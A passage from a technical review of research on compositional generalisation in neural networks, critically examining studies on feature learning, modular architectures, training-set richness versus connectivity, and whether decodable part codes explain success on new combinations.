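and answer "same" when f is positive. For a pair of 3s, the second term vanishes and f is 6. For 3 and 1, with ρ = 10, f is 4 − 20 = −16. Networks that learned features developed weights of this kind, with some units adding the two objects and others subtracting them. Lazy networks did not.

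Tong and Pehlevan trained each network on pairs drawn from a limited set of objects and tested it on new objects. Their theory predicts that networks that learn features reach about 97% accuracy after training on five objects, however many dimensions the objects have, and simulations agreed closely. For lazy networks, the number of training objects needed can grow with the square of the number of dimensions. More feature learning also helped in two tasks with images of abstract patterns and shapes. With photographs, however, the network with the strongest feature learning did worst, possibly because it overfitted the few training images. These tests use new objects rather than new combinations of familiar ones, so they are more direct evidence that feature learning matters for abstraction than that it matters for composition.

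### Built-in modules and pressure from noise

Small initial weights are not always enough either. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied deep linear networks that start from small random weights. Each input describes an object by binary features such as size, shape and colour, along with a label unique to that object. Some outputs depend on a single feature, and others are specific to the object. A network that used only the features to produce the single-feature outputs would need few examples. Three binary features give eight objects, but three chosen at random determine this mapping 57% of the time, and four determine it 91% of the time.

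Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary, fully connected network never learns a purely feature-based mapping on any dataset of this kind. The unique labels also predict the feature outputs, so gradient descent puts some weight on them. In a simple case with three features and one label per object, a network trained on all eight objects draws 8/9 of each feature output from the correct feature and 1/9 from the label. With an unfamiliar label, the output would be weaker but still have the correct sign, so a network can fail the proof's strict standard and still answer correctly.

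Adding modules only partly solves the problem. When the researchers gave the two kinds of output separate hidden layers, the feature module still received the unique labels and used them. The mapping became purely feature-based only when the features were this module's sole input. An architecture can guarantee modules, but each module specialises only if its inputs allow nothing else, and here the researchers had to choose those inputs by hand. How a network could find the right division itself remains an open question.

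The interference also appeared in a nonlinear network that received images of three handwritten digits in a row. It had to name each digit and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 unrelated categories. When the two outputs shared layers, the whole-number output interfered with the digit output. A network that divided its filters between the two outputs named the individual digits in test images with almost no error. However, the 1,000 categories reward a conjunctive code, so part of the problem came from the training task.

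In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) looked for a pressure that would create modules without anyone assigning them. Their network received four numbers and had to compute a different nonlinear function of each. It could process the numbers in separate channels, or mix them early and separate them later. Many more solutions mix the numbers than keep them separate, and training without noise produced mixed solutions.

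The researchers then added noise to the hidden units during training. Noise of constant size had no modularising effect, but noise that grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, produced four separate channels. In a mixed solution, contributions from irrelevant inputs have to cancel, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. Constant noise is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights, which costs the same whether or not the channels mix. Qian and colleagues could replace the activity-dependent noise with a penalty that multiplies each unit's squared activity h² by its squared outgoing weights:

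L = Σ w²h².

This penalty worked with ReLU-type units, but much less well with units whose activity levels off, such as sigmoid units.

Weight decay helped Zhang, Lin and colleagues' transformers generalise, but the same kind of penalty did not produce modules in Qian and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because a code can be compositional without the separate neurons that modules require. Qian and colleagues also confirmed that a plain penalty on activity, as in Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument, produces modules, although it left some neurons permanently inactive.

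Even with the new penalty, the number of examples needed for modules to emerge rose exponentially with the number of functions. Qian and colleagues estimated that if one function took 10 examples, two would take about 200 and four about 40,000. The benefits were easier to obtain when the modules were built in from the start. In another experiment, networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs were positive or both were negative. A network with separate initial channels for the two inputs was almost as accurate when the signs differed, while a fully connected network was much worse.

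### A rival explanation or a condition

The experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues are the best evidence for the network as a rival explanation. Their training set met every environmental condition discussed so far, but the initial weights still determined whether the network learned single operations or pairs. The tasks therefore cannot explain why one network generalises and another trained on the same tasks does not.

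Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide the strongest theoretical support for treating the network as a condition instead. They solved the training of a two-layer linear network with two binary factors, shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of the conjunctive component (which depends on the particular pairing of shape and colour) divided by the strength of the shape component. The parallelism score for shape is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), and after unlimited training it reaches

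α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the target outputs. If the conjunctive component is as strong as the shape component in the inputs (νₓ = 1) and a quarter as strong in the targets (ν_y = 0.25), the final score is 0.33. If the targets contain no conjunctive component, the score is 1, whatever the inputs.

Nonzero initial weights do not appear in this formula for the final score, but they do affect how the score changes during training. When shape dominates overall, smaller initial weights let the score rise higher before it settles at its final value, and with very small weights it stays close to 1 for a long time. A researcher who stopped training in that period would see an almost perfectly separable code that would not last if training continued, so the initial weights can determine the result in practice.

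The architecture can also change the final representation. In Yang and colleagues' theory, deeper linear networks end with codes that are more parallel if the targets are more separable than the inputs, and small convolutional networks showed the same trend with depth. With ReLU units, the code depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, so even targets with no conjunctive component do not guarantee a parallel code.

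Other evidence suggests that the network's effect depends on its tasks. Flesch and colleagues describe recurrent networks that developed structured codes for tasks in which the response to a stimulus depended on context, and unstructured codes when it did not. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) uses linear networks to argue that the same learning dynamics could produce lasting failure, gradual generalisation or sudden inference, depending on how the training evidence is organised. This is the converse of the result from Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

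Overall, the environmental views seem to hold mainly on the condition that the network is suited to learning the structure in its tasks. Feature learning and suitable architectures help a network learn that structure, but feature learning can also pick up conjunctive structure, as it did with Jarvis and colleagues' labels. The network has a more independent role when the tasks don't determine the answer. In Qian and colleagues' bell-shaped task, positive values of one input never occurred with negative values of the other, so the training set consisted of two essentially unconnected groups. The network with separate channels still usually learned the intended function, but in two or three runs out of twenty it learned another that fitted the training data equally well and was wrong elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the initial weights and the training algorithm determine which function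 emerges.

The initial weights may come from earlier experience. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks whose initial weights were optimised for learning new functions quickly, in a domain where the functions share parts. Changing one part of a function then corresponded to a similar shift in the weights across different functions. A good starting point for such a network comes partly from the environment in which its initial weights were optimised.

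## Whether richness can be separated from task structure

The variety of a network's training tasks and the links between those tasks usually increase together, so most of the experiments described so far cannot show which of the two gives a network separate codes. In April 2026, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts tried to separate the effects of variety and links. They first varied the share of the task grid used in training, then kept that share constant and changed which tasks it included.

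### Grids, graphs and three kinds of network

Most of the results come from a four-by-four grid of tasks, which crosses four features with four fingers. There are 16 stimuli and eight responses, and guessing among the eight gives 12.5% accuracy. The "poor" environment contains 4 of the 16 tasks, the "middle" one 8 and the "rich" one 12. In a three-by-three grid, the poor environment has 3 of the 9 tasks and the rich one has 6.

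Each network trains in two rounds. In the first, it trains on the initial tasks with feedback until it makes no errors in four consecutive passes through the data. A test on new tasks, with the weights frozen, then measures generalisation. In the second round, the network trains on the new tasks with feedback, and a final test on the initial tasks measures how much it has forgotten. Each result is an average over 50 runs with different random initial weights.

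In Zhang and colleagues' graphs, each task is a line between two cues, and the path length between any two cues is the smallest number of lines connecting them. The average path length over all 28 pairs of cues measures how closely a set of tasks is linked, and it is infinite if the set is disconnected. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight tasks from 16, but most differ only in the labels of the cues or in which cues count as sensory and which as motor. After the researchers removed these duplicates, 32 sets remained, of which 17 are connected and 15 are not.

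In the connected sets, the average path length ranges from 2 to 2.64. In the set with the shortest average, one sensory cue appears with all four motor cues, and one motor cue appears with all four sensory cues. These pairings make up seven of the eight tasks, and the eighth joins two of the remaining cues. Another set forms a ring in which every cue appears in exactly two tasks, and averages 2.29.

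The researchers compared three kinds of network. The plain network receives the cues and the stimulus together and passes them through ordinary layers. The two attention networks process the cues in a separate layer and split its output into two parts, one that acts on the stimulus early in processing and one that acts later. Training determines which cue influences which part. In one attention network, the gating network, the cue signals multiply the activity, so they can suppress an irrelevant feature. In the other, the concatenation network, they join the activity as additional inputs, and later layers have to learn how to use them. The attention networks were smaller than the plain one, so their size does not explain their better results.

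### Generalisation and forgetting

The scores for the four-by-four grid are below. The ranges for the attention networks combine the gating and concatenation versions, and the last two rows also combine two training sets each.

| Initial training set | Plain network, new tasks | Attention networks, new tasks | Plain network, initial tasks after the second round | Attention networks, initial tasks after the second round |
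|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (8 tasks) | 43.65% | 54.00–81.12% | 71.26% | 85.27–93.07% |
| Rich (12 tasks) | 65.97% | 76.19–94.97% | 87.93% | 95.64–98.14% |
| Connected (8 tasks) | 38.17–43.47% | 54.36–88.15% | 57.17–73.08% | 89.13–97.63% |
| Disconnected (8 tasks) | 0–16.12% | 0–65.34% | 1.46–51.73% | 14.97–89.54% |

Richer training helped every network generalise and remember. In the poor environment, the plain network kept 57.85% accuracy on its initial tasks, and the attention networks kept 64.37% to 73.22%. Connected sets also gave better results than disconnected sets with the same number of tasks. With a well-connected set of eight tasks, the attention networks performed almost as well as they did in the rich environment, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that connectivity can partly make up for limited variety.

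A score of about 50% is a better standard than guessing for judging accuracy on new tasks, because a network can reach it with the correct finger alone. The plain network's 43.65% is therefore no evidence that it carried over what it had learned about the features, and a score of 54% is weak evidence. The plain network clearly passed this standard only in the rich environment.

The researchers also trained networks on all 17 connected sets. On new tasks, the gating network scored 83.69% to 93.27%, the concatenation network 53.10% to 72.83%, and the plain network 35.30% to 45.55%. The concatenation network did better when the cues were more closely linked, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and average path length. The correlation for the gating network was weaker and not statistically significant, probably because its scores were close to the maximum. A version with a narrow layer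 before the second attention stage did show the effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain networks do not use closer links. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect in attention networks, because the correlation for the larger of their two plain networks was −0.51 (p = 0.12), which does not rule out a moderate effect.

This comparison is the best evidence in the study that arrangement affects performance. All 17 sets have eight tasks, include every cue and supply the same amount of data. Still, path length is an imperfect measure of what helps a network with new tasks. In both the two-hub set and the ring, the two cues of every untrained task are three lines apart. The averages differ only because cues of the same type are closer together in the two-hub set, and two sensory cues never form a task. The sets also differ in how evenly they use the cues. In the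 ring every cue appears twice, whereas in the two-hub set each hub appears four times and four other cues appear once. A correlation with average path length could partly reflect this difference in cue use.

Among the connected sets, however, the plain network retained its initial tasks better when the cues were farther apart, with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers attribute this to interference. Tasks with a common cue use some of the same weights, and a plain network has no mechanism for selecting which weights to reuse, so learning a new task disrupts the old ones. The attention networks kept at least 90% accuracy on the initial tasks in all 17 cases.

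### Richness for the codes, connectivity for their use

To find out why the attention networks did better, Zhang and colleagues measured cue sensitivity, the similarity between a layer's average activity in a trained task and in an untrained task that differs in one cue. In the poor environment, both attention networks responded to cue changes weakly and without a clear pattern. In the middle and rich environments, one part of the gating network's cue layer responded mainly to the sensory cue and the other mainly to the motor cue, while later layers changed little with either. The concatenation network developed the same pattern, with a weaker response to the sensory cue. The plain network became more sensitive to the motor cue with richer training, but none of its layers responded to only one cue.

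The researchers then compared two connected and two disconnected sets of eight tasks. Cue sensitivity was very similar in all four sets, but accuracy on new tasks differed. They conclude that richness is the main source of the separate cue codes and connectivity determines whether a network can reuse those codes in new tasks.

These separate roles for richness and connectivity are plausible. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory shows that the choice of training combinations can limit generalisation even when the codes are fixed and perfectly separate, so connectivity could affect performance without changing the codes. Independent evidence also supports the role of richness. The image networks in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* developed strongly additive codes only when training covered most of the combinations, although much smaller training sets were already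 connected.

However, the experiments of Zhang and colleagues support the conclusion much less than the number of runs suggests, mainly because few of their comparisons change richness or connectivity while holding the other fixed.

### Only the middle condition can separate them

Connecting all the cues takes at least five tasks in the three-by-three grid and seven in the four-by-four grid. The poor environments have only three and four tasks, respectively, so every poor set is disconnected.

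A rich set that includes every cue has too many tasks to be disconnected. The largest disconnected set with every cue consists of one task that shares no cues with the others, plus every combination of the remaining cues. This gives 1 + 4 = 5 tasks in the three-by-three grid and 1 + 9 = 10 in the four-by-four grid, while the rich environments have 6 and 12.

Any comparison between a poor and a rich environment therefore changes both variables. Only the middle condition, with eight tasks, allows connected and disconnected sets of the same size. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison at eight tasks because richer sets tend to be more connected, which might partly explain the benefits of richness. But their evidence that richness forms the codes comes from comparing the poor environment with the other two, and that comparison cannot separate richness from connectedness.

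The poor environment is also limited by how its tasks pair the cues. Its four tasks include all eight cues, so they are equivalent to the diagonal of the grid, where each cue appears with only one partner. The network can learn such a set without treating the two kinds of cue differently, so one would expect weak and diffuse cue sensitivity however many cues there were. The diagonal of a hundred-by-hundred grid would have a hundred tasks and the same problem. The codes may become structured in the middle environment because cues now appear with more than one partner, which depends on how the tasks pair the cues as much as on how many tasks there are.

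Zhang and colleagues have a good reply to this, because the disconnected middle sets also produced structured cue sensitivity. If networks develop separate codes without a connected training set, connection is not necessary for those codes. The strength of this reply depends on which disconnected sets they used.

### Disconnected sets with untrained cues

A set of tasks can be disconnected because the tasks form separate groups or because one of the cues does not appear in any task. The theoretical argument for connectivity concerns separate groups, whereas a missing cue is a failure of coverage.

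Of the 15 disconnected sets of eight tasks, 11 leave out at least one cue. The four that include every cue are

- two blocks of four tasks each,
- a group of two tasks and a group of six,
- an isolated task and seven of the nine combinations of the other cues, in two different versions.

At least one of the two disconnected sets that Zhang and colleagues tested is of the wrong kind, because its eight test tasks all require a finger that the network never used in training. They explain that the set is disconnected because no path leads from the third and fourth motor cues to any other cue. Those two cues therefore appear in no training task. The eight training tasks must be all the combinations of the four sensory cues with the first two motor cues, which leaves only tasks with the third or fourth motor cue for the test.

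This would explain why the ranges for disconnected sets start at 0% for both kinds of network, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The two missing fingers were never the correct answer in the first round, so the network learned not to use them. In the second round they were always the correct answer, which could also explain why the plain network fell to 1.46% on its initial tasks. These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about connectivity.

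The other disconnected set presumably produced the upper ends of the ranges, 16.12% for the plain network and 65.34% for the better attention network. These scores are far below the 38% and 88% that such networks reached with connected sets. Disconnected sets therefore seem to do worse even without the two unused fingers, though by less than the full ranges imply.

The set with two missing fingers is an even weaker test for the cue codes. Its tasks use six cues, and every trained sensory cue appears with every trained motor cue, so the trained cues are as connected as they could be. A defender of the arrangement view would therefore predict similar codes in this set and in the connected sets.

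The set also cannot show whether the network separated the two kinds of cue. Cue sensitivity compares a trained task with an untrained one that differs in a single cue. When the training set consists of complete columns of the grid, every such pair differs only in the motor cue. The paper notes that this set allows only one kind of comparison but says it is for the sensory cue, so one of the two descriptions probably has the labels reversed. Either way, half of the evidence for a separate code is missing. The finding that connectivity leaves the codes unchanged therefore rests mainly on one disconnected set, and 50 runs with that set cannot show whether others would give the same result.

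### What else changed with richness

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of combinations within each grid, so their results cannot show whether more cues would help. Their explanation sometimes suggests that kind of richness.

Richer environments also provided more training. Each task contributes 5,000 trials, so one pass through the data has 20,000 trials in the poor environment and 60,000 in the rich one, or 625 and 1,875 weight updates at 32 trials per update. The additional trials contain few new examples, since each task has only 16 stimuli and each appears hundreds of times. Still, a network in the rich environment is trained on each cue about three times as much per pass, and this extra training might separate the codes even without more variety.

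Other studies suggest that extra data is not the main reason richness improves generalisation. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained image-recognition networks to name an object and the angle from which it was seen. They increased the number of object-angle combinations while keeping the number of pictures constant. Accuracy on new combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on the trained ones fell somewhat.

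Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found much the same in networks that generate pictures. Training on many combinations with few pictures of each gave better results than training on few combinations with many pictures of each. Neither study varied connectivity independently, so the two studies address the problem of extra data but not the confound with arrangement.

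The forgetting results have a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues used four new tasks in the second round when they compared poor, middle and rich environments, but all eight remaining tasks when they compared connected and disconnected sets. Learning twice as many new tasks gives a network more opportunity to overwrite old ones, so the amounts of forgetting in the two comparisons can't be compared directly.

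Details of the training procedure may also have large effects. *Leveraging Multi-task Structure for Cognitive Flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that the concatenation network reached 83% to 98% accuracy on new tasks after connected training and 100% in the rich environment. In the 2026 version, the corresponding network scored only 53.10% to 72.83% across the connected sets, although the task and the general network design were the same. The 2025 description does not mention early stopping, so longer training might explain part of the gap, but this is a guess. Connected sets were better in both versions, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

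### The cue pathway and the measure

Some of the separation is built into the attention networks. The task has two cues, and the cue layer has two parts that act at different stages. The order of the stages suits the task, because a network can first select the relevant feature and then choose the finger. Training still has to send each cue to the appropriate part, and in the poor environment it did not do so clearly. But the network has much less to learn than one that receives everything through a single input.

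The design also affects what can be inferred from the later layers. The layer between the two attention stages receives only the early part of the cue signal. If that part carries the sensory cue, a change of finger cannot affect the layer, so the layer's insensitivity to the motor cue follows from the wiring. The researchers describe this pattern as evidence that the network extracts the cues early and then processes the stimulus in a stable form. They may be right, but much of the stability comes from the design.

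The plain network is the better test of whether an environment alone can produce separate codes, and its codes remained mixed at every level of richness. Even on Zhang and colleagues' reading, richness produced separate codes only in networks with a separate pathway for cues. They emphasise this interaction between richness and architecture. They add that no architecture can be best for every environment, and they expect plain networks to do better where tasks are not made of reusable parts.

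Cue sensitivity is also poorly suited to detecting the effects of connectivity, because it measures the size of a change in activity but not its direction. Suppose the training tasks form two blocks, each with two features and two fingers. Within a block, the network can learn separate codes for feature and finger. But switching from the first finger to the second could move the activity in one direction for features from the first block and in another for features from the second. If the size of the change were the same in all cases, cue sensitivity would be the same as in a connected set, even though the finger codes depended on the feature.

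Cues absent from training create a further problem. Each cue has its own input units, and if these are always off during training, their outgoing weights stay at their random initial values. Switching to an untrained motor cue therefore replaces a learned pattern of activity with a random one, which makes the layer appear sensitive to motor cues even though the network has learned nothing about the untrained one.

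Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cue sensitivity captures only one aspect of how a network organises its activity and does not fully explain how the network reuses its codes. They add that their tasks are simple, that larger and noisier environments might give different results, and that tasks can be related in ways other than shared cues, such as in a hierarchy. The small number of disconnected sets and the untrained cues seem to weaken the claim about codes more than these limitations do.

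### Evidence from other comparisons

Results differ for measures that depend on how codes line up. In one experiment, Schug and colleagues trained a linear readout to identify a task's modules from the code that the student network had inferred for it, then tested the readout on new combinations of modules. When the training tasks were connected, the readout recovered the modules almost perfectly, with an R² close to 1. The score dropped significantly when the tasks were disconnected, even though the student had encountered every module. The same thing happened with a student whose design did not match the teacher's, where there was no particular reason to expect a linear code.

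Disconnecting the tasks therefore damaged the codes themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that connectivity matters only for using them. Unlike the networks of Zhang and colleagues, these networks combine sets of weights and have to infer each task from examples instead of reading it from a cue. Explicit cues may make the codes less dependent on connectivity. But the readout also had to work across groups of modules that never occurred together in training, so it tested for the kind of mismatch that cue sensitivity misses.

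Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a design close to the four-by-four grid in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. They trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers. They kept the total number of demonstrations constant and included every object and every container in training. Success on new pairs was poor when training covered only a few of the 16 tasks, and it levelled off once training covered about eight.

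This removes the problem of extra data but not the confound with connectivity. Four tasks cannot connect four objects and four containers, whereas about 93% of the eight-task sets that include every object and container are connected. Success may have levelled off at eight tasks because the robot had seen half of the combinations, or because nearly all such sets are connected.

In a longer task, the robot also had to press one of four buttons, which gave 64 possible tasks. When the number of training tasks was the same, success was generally higher on new tasks that had more of their pairs (object and container, object and button, or container and button) in the training set. Wang and colleagues also chose 16 tasks that contain every pair exactly once. Training on these gave 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. The arrangement of training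 tasks clearly affected success when richness and the amount of data were constant, but the study did not test whether the robot's internal codes for objects and containers were separate.

### A design that would separate them

The grid that Zhang and colleagues used already contains one nearly ideal comparison. Among their 32 sets of eight tasks, exactly two use every cue twice. One consists of two separate blocks, and the other is the ring. Replacing two tasks turns the blocks into the ring:

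| | Finger 1 | Finger 2 | Finger 3 | Finger 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1** | Blocks only | Both sets | Ring only | Test |
| **Feature 2** | Both sets | Both sets | Test | Test |
| **Feature 3** | Ring only | Test | Blocks only | Both sets |
| **Feature 4** | Test | Test | Both sets | Both sets |

The two sets share six tasks and have the same number of trials and the same amount of practice with each cue. Another six tasks are in neither set, so researchers can test both groups of networks on those. If the groups differ in accuracy or in their codes, the links between the cues are the only environmental explanation left.

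Testing richness requires the opposite comparison, in which the number of tasks changes but every set is connected. One can start with the ring, which leaves eight tasks untrained, and reserve four of those for the test, one from each row and column. Adding the other four to the training set gives 12 tasks, with each cue in three of them. The two cues of each test task are three lines apart in both sets, so the added tasks do not bring the test closer to the training set by that measure. Madan and colleagues used a similar scheme, with one fixed set of test combinations and equal practice for every row and column.

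The total number of trials and weight updates should also be the same, so the richer set will have fewer trials per task. Sethi and colleagues show that this can be done. In a separate test of whether more data helps networks draw objects in sizes, positions, rotations and numbers outside the trained range, they increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures while keeping the number of updates almost constant.

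With a larger grid, researchers could vary both factors in one experiment. In an eight-by-eight grid, they could divide the cues into two groups, each with four sensory and four motor cues. A poor set would contain a ring of eight tasks in each group, or 25% of the grid in total. A rich set would contain all 16 tasks in each group, or 50%. Both sets would include every cue but be disconnected, and exchanging two tasks as in the table would connect either of them. All four resulting training sets would omit the same 30 tasks that pair cues from different groups, and these could serve as the test.

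If Zhang and colleagues are right, the codes should be more separate in the two rich sets, and connecting the groups should improve accuracy without changing the codes. If arrangement also shapes the codes, connecting the groups should make the codes more consistent between groups. The parallelism score for a change of finger is a suitable measure, computed once for features within a group and once for features from different groups. Cue sensitivity could not distinguish these outcomes.

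Richness and task structure would still be partly entangled. Adding tasks to a connected set cannot lengthen the paths between its cues, so researchers can separate richness from connectedness more completely than from average path length. They could also study the number of cues while always using half of the possible tasks, by comparing a four-by-four grid with two tasks per cue and an eight-by-eight grid with four tasks per cue, but each cue in the larger grid would then also have more partners.

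Any such experiment should include a plain network, because a cue layer with two parts may separate the cues in environments where other networks would not. Researchers should also vary the size of the initial weights, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this alone could determine whether a transformer learned single operations or whole pairs. Otherwise, if a plain network fails to develop separate codes in all four environments, the reason might only be that its initial weights were too large.

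## The case that compositional representations explain success on new combinations

Suppose a network correctly performs "attend to shape, answer with the middle finger" without having practised it, and researchers find separate codes for the two cues in its activity. The codes may explain the success, or they may be a by-product of the training that caused it. To show that they explain it, researchers need three kinds of evidence:

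- Networks that succeed on new combinations have the codes, and networks that fail lack them.
- The network uses the codes to compute its answers.
- Changing the codes, with everything else held constant, changes whether the network succeeds.

Without evidence from changing the codes, the finding remains a correlation, because longer training or more varied tasks could produce separate codes and also improve accuracy separately. The change must also be selective. Deleting the shape code makes the network fail on every shape task, including those it practised, which shows only that it needs information about the cue. A more informative test would keep the information but change its arrangement, for example with a training penalty that makes the shape code differ from finger to finger while accuracy on the trained tasks stays the same.

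### Plain networks and tasks built from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, provide the most systematic evidence that separate codes accompany success. They use the same kind of teacher as Schug and colleagues, a network whose weights are a sum of modules. Each task combines up to K of the teacher's M modules, each at a strength between 0.5 and 1. The student, however, is a plain ReLU network with no built-in modules. It receives a description of the task along with the stimulus and must perform new tasks without further adjustment.

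The number of possible tasks grows very quickly. Even ignoring the strengths, there are 56 ways to choose three modules from eight, 560 ways to choose three from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32. Redhardt and colleagues varied M, K and the share of combinations they held out, from 12.5% to 99%. Whichever of the three they changed, performance on new combinations improved as the number of training tasks rose. They counted a network as successful if its outputs on new tasks matched the teacher's with an R² above 0.95. The number of training tasks needed to reach this threshold grew sub-exponentially, and more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger families required a smaller share. A smaller share of a larger family can still contain more combinations, since 1% of the ways to choose six modules from 32 is about 9,000, while 87.5% of the ways to choose three from eight is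 49.

Larger networks also did better, provided they had enough training tasks. They could have done worse, because a larger network can memorise more tasks, and Schug and colleagues had found that oversized students sometimes learn a separate solution for each combination. But their oversized students recovered the modules well when the tasks used the modules in continuously varying amounts. The strengths in the newer study also vary, in steps of 0.1, which may be why the larger networks did not do worse.

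Transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain networks. A teacher with three hidden layers made the problem noticeably harder, but more training tasks still helped. The main findings also held in a grid world where each task combined several preferences for objects.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a compact solution exists. A ReLU network can approximate any single-layer teacher of this kind to within an error ε, using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to

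1/√ε + M.

The proof constructs the network in two steps. It first adds up the modules to get the weights for the current task, which is easy because the sum is linear in the module strengths. It then has to multiply these weights by the stimulus. A ReLU network cannot multiply two numbers directly, but

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

so it is enough to approximate squares. The network can do this with short straight lines. With n of them between 0 and 1, the largest error is 1/(4n²), so ten times as many lines make the error a hundred times smaller. The number of multiplications depends on the size of the teacher's layers and not on how many modules it has. Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore at most roughly doubles the neurons required, while the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960.

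The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this solution. Redhardt and colleagues suspect that it often does because training tends to favour simple solutions, and the compositional one becomes far simpler than memorisation as the family grows. They leave open the conditions under which this happens.

The first step of the construction matters most for the role of representations because it requires the module strengths in a form that the network can add up directly. If the task description scrambles them, the network has to unscramble them first. A network that has learned something like the constructed solution should therefore contain a linear code for the modules even when its input does not.

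### Six ways to describe a task

To test this, Redhardt and colleagues described the tasks to their networks in six ways. Three descriptions are linear, meaning that a linear readout can recover the module strengths from them:

- the list of strengths itself,
- a rotated version of the list, in which each number mixes several strengths,
- an instruction in words.

The other three are nonlinear:

- the output of another network that scrambles the list without losing information,
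- an "interval shuffle", which cuts the range of possible strengths into intervals and rearranges them, as if someone had sawn up a ruler and glued the pieces together in a different order,
- a set of examples of the task's inputs and correct outputs.

The scores below are R² values for a teacher with 16 modules, where each task combines up to three. The researchers fitted each linear readout on the training tasks and scored it on new combinations, a stricter test than ordinary decoding.

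| Task description | Modules decoded from the description | Modules decoded from the third hidden layer | Performance on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rotated list | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Scrambling network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The high scores in the first three rows are weak evidence of what the networks learned, because a network could pass on the linear code it received. In the last three rows, the networks had to construct the code. The clearest case is the description by examples. The readout from the description did worse than always guessing the average, but a linear readout from the hidden layer recovered most of the information.

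The grid world gave similar results. Accuracy on new combinations was 92% with the linear descriptions and 82% to 84% with the two nonlinear ones that the researchers could use there. With the nonlinear descriptions, the modules were easier to decode from the second layer than from the first, as one would expect if the network first unscrambled its input.

Networks that failed on new combinations mostly lacked the code. For teachers with eight modules, Redhardt and colleagues found that decodability accounted for 94% to 100% of the variance in performance on new combinations across networks trained on different shares of the combinations. Across networks of different sizes, it accounted for 84% to 93%. Networks that generalised badly lost the code in their deeper layers even when their input was the plain list of strengths, which contains the code perfectly.

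The relationship is too close to dismiss easily, but it has two possible explanations besides the proposed one. The compared networks differed in training tasks or in size, and either difference could improve both the code and the performance without one causing the other. A better test would compare networks with the same size and training, only some of which happened to succeed. The code could also be a consequence of success, since a network can hardly perform a new task correctly without carrying information about which task it is.

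A second theorem makes part of this argument precise. Suppose a model is correct on more than 99% of cases across the whole family, and any two tasks give the same answer on fewer than 80% of stimuli. Then some function can identify the modules from the task description with a probability of at least 90%. This function may be arbitrarily complicated, and its input is the description, not the network's activity. The theorem therefore explains why the information has to be available, but not why successful networks represent it linearly, as experiments show they do.

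### Training sets with gaps

Redhardt and colleagues also varied which tasks they trained on, again with 16 modules and up to three per task. They compared random sets that covered and connected all the modules with five other kinds:

- balanced sets, in which every module appears equally often,
- non-covering sets, which leave out every task that uses one particular module,
- disconnected sets, which divide the modules into two groups and never combine modules from both,
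- sets in which every task includes at least one of a few popular modules,
- sets in which a few unpopular modules each appear in a single task.

Networks did worse on new combinations after training on non-covering or disconnected sets. Schug and colleagues' counterexample for disconnected tasks applies to any learner, including plain networks. Popular modules did not hurt performance, which suggests that uneven practice is not a problem in itself. Unpopular modules noticeably reduced performance, even though these training sets covered and connected all the modules. The researchers suggest that a network can easily memorise a module that appears only once. In practice, a module probably has to be combined with several others before a network learns to reuse it, which is more than coverage and connectivity require.

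These experiments change the environment and measure the effect on success, so they are good evidence about what causes generalisation. They are weaker evidence about whether the codes explain it, because a disconnected training set could affect performance through the codes or through the layers that read them. The same is true of an experiment in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, where adding one linking fact to the training data raised accuracy on held-out combinations from 3–11% to 77–100%.

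### Image generators that fail to combine parts

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether decodable parts also accompany success in practical systems, using four openly available image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote 27 families of prompts. The prompts in one family describe an animal with food for eyes wearing an item of clothing, such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. They generated images of every combination in each family with each generator. They then used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the parts of each image, and counted an image as a success only if all of its parts matched the prompt.

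The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the same parts from each generator's internal activity, and tested them on combinations left out of the classifiers' training. They avoided layers that receive the text of the prompt directly, because decoding there would be trivial. Families with more decodable parts had higher success rates. Decodability accounted for 49% of the variance in success for FLUX.1-dev, and 50%, 66% and 76% for the three versions of Stable Diffusion.

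This evidence is much weaker than that from the module tasks. The classifiers used activity from several stages of the drawing process, including the last. If a generator has drawn a bear without its hat, the hat is probably hard to decode at the last stage because it is not in the picture. Measuring decodability only at an early stage, before the mistake was visible, would be a better test. The families also differ in difficulty, and one requires as many as twenty objects of the same kind. It is also not known which combinations were in the generators' training data, so some of the successes may have involved familiar ones.

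### Rules in people and in pretrained networks

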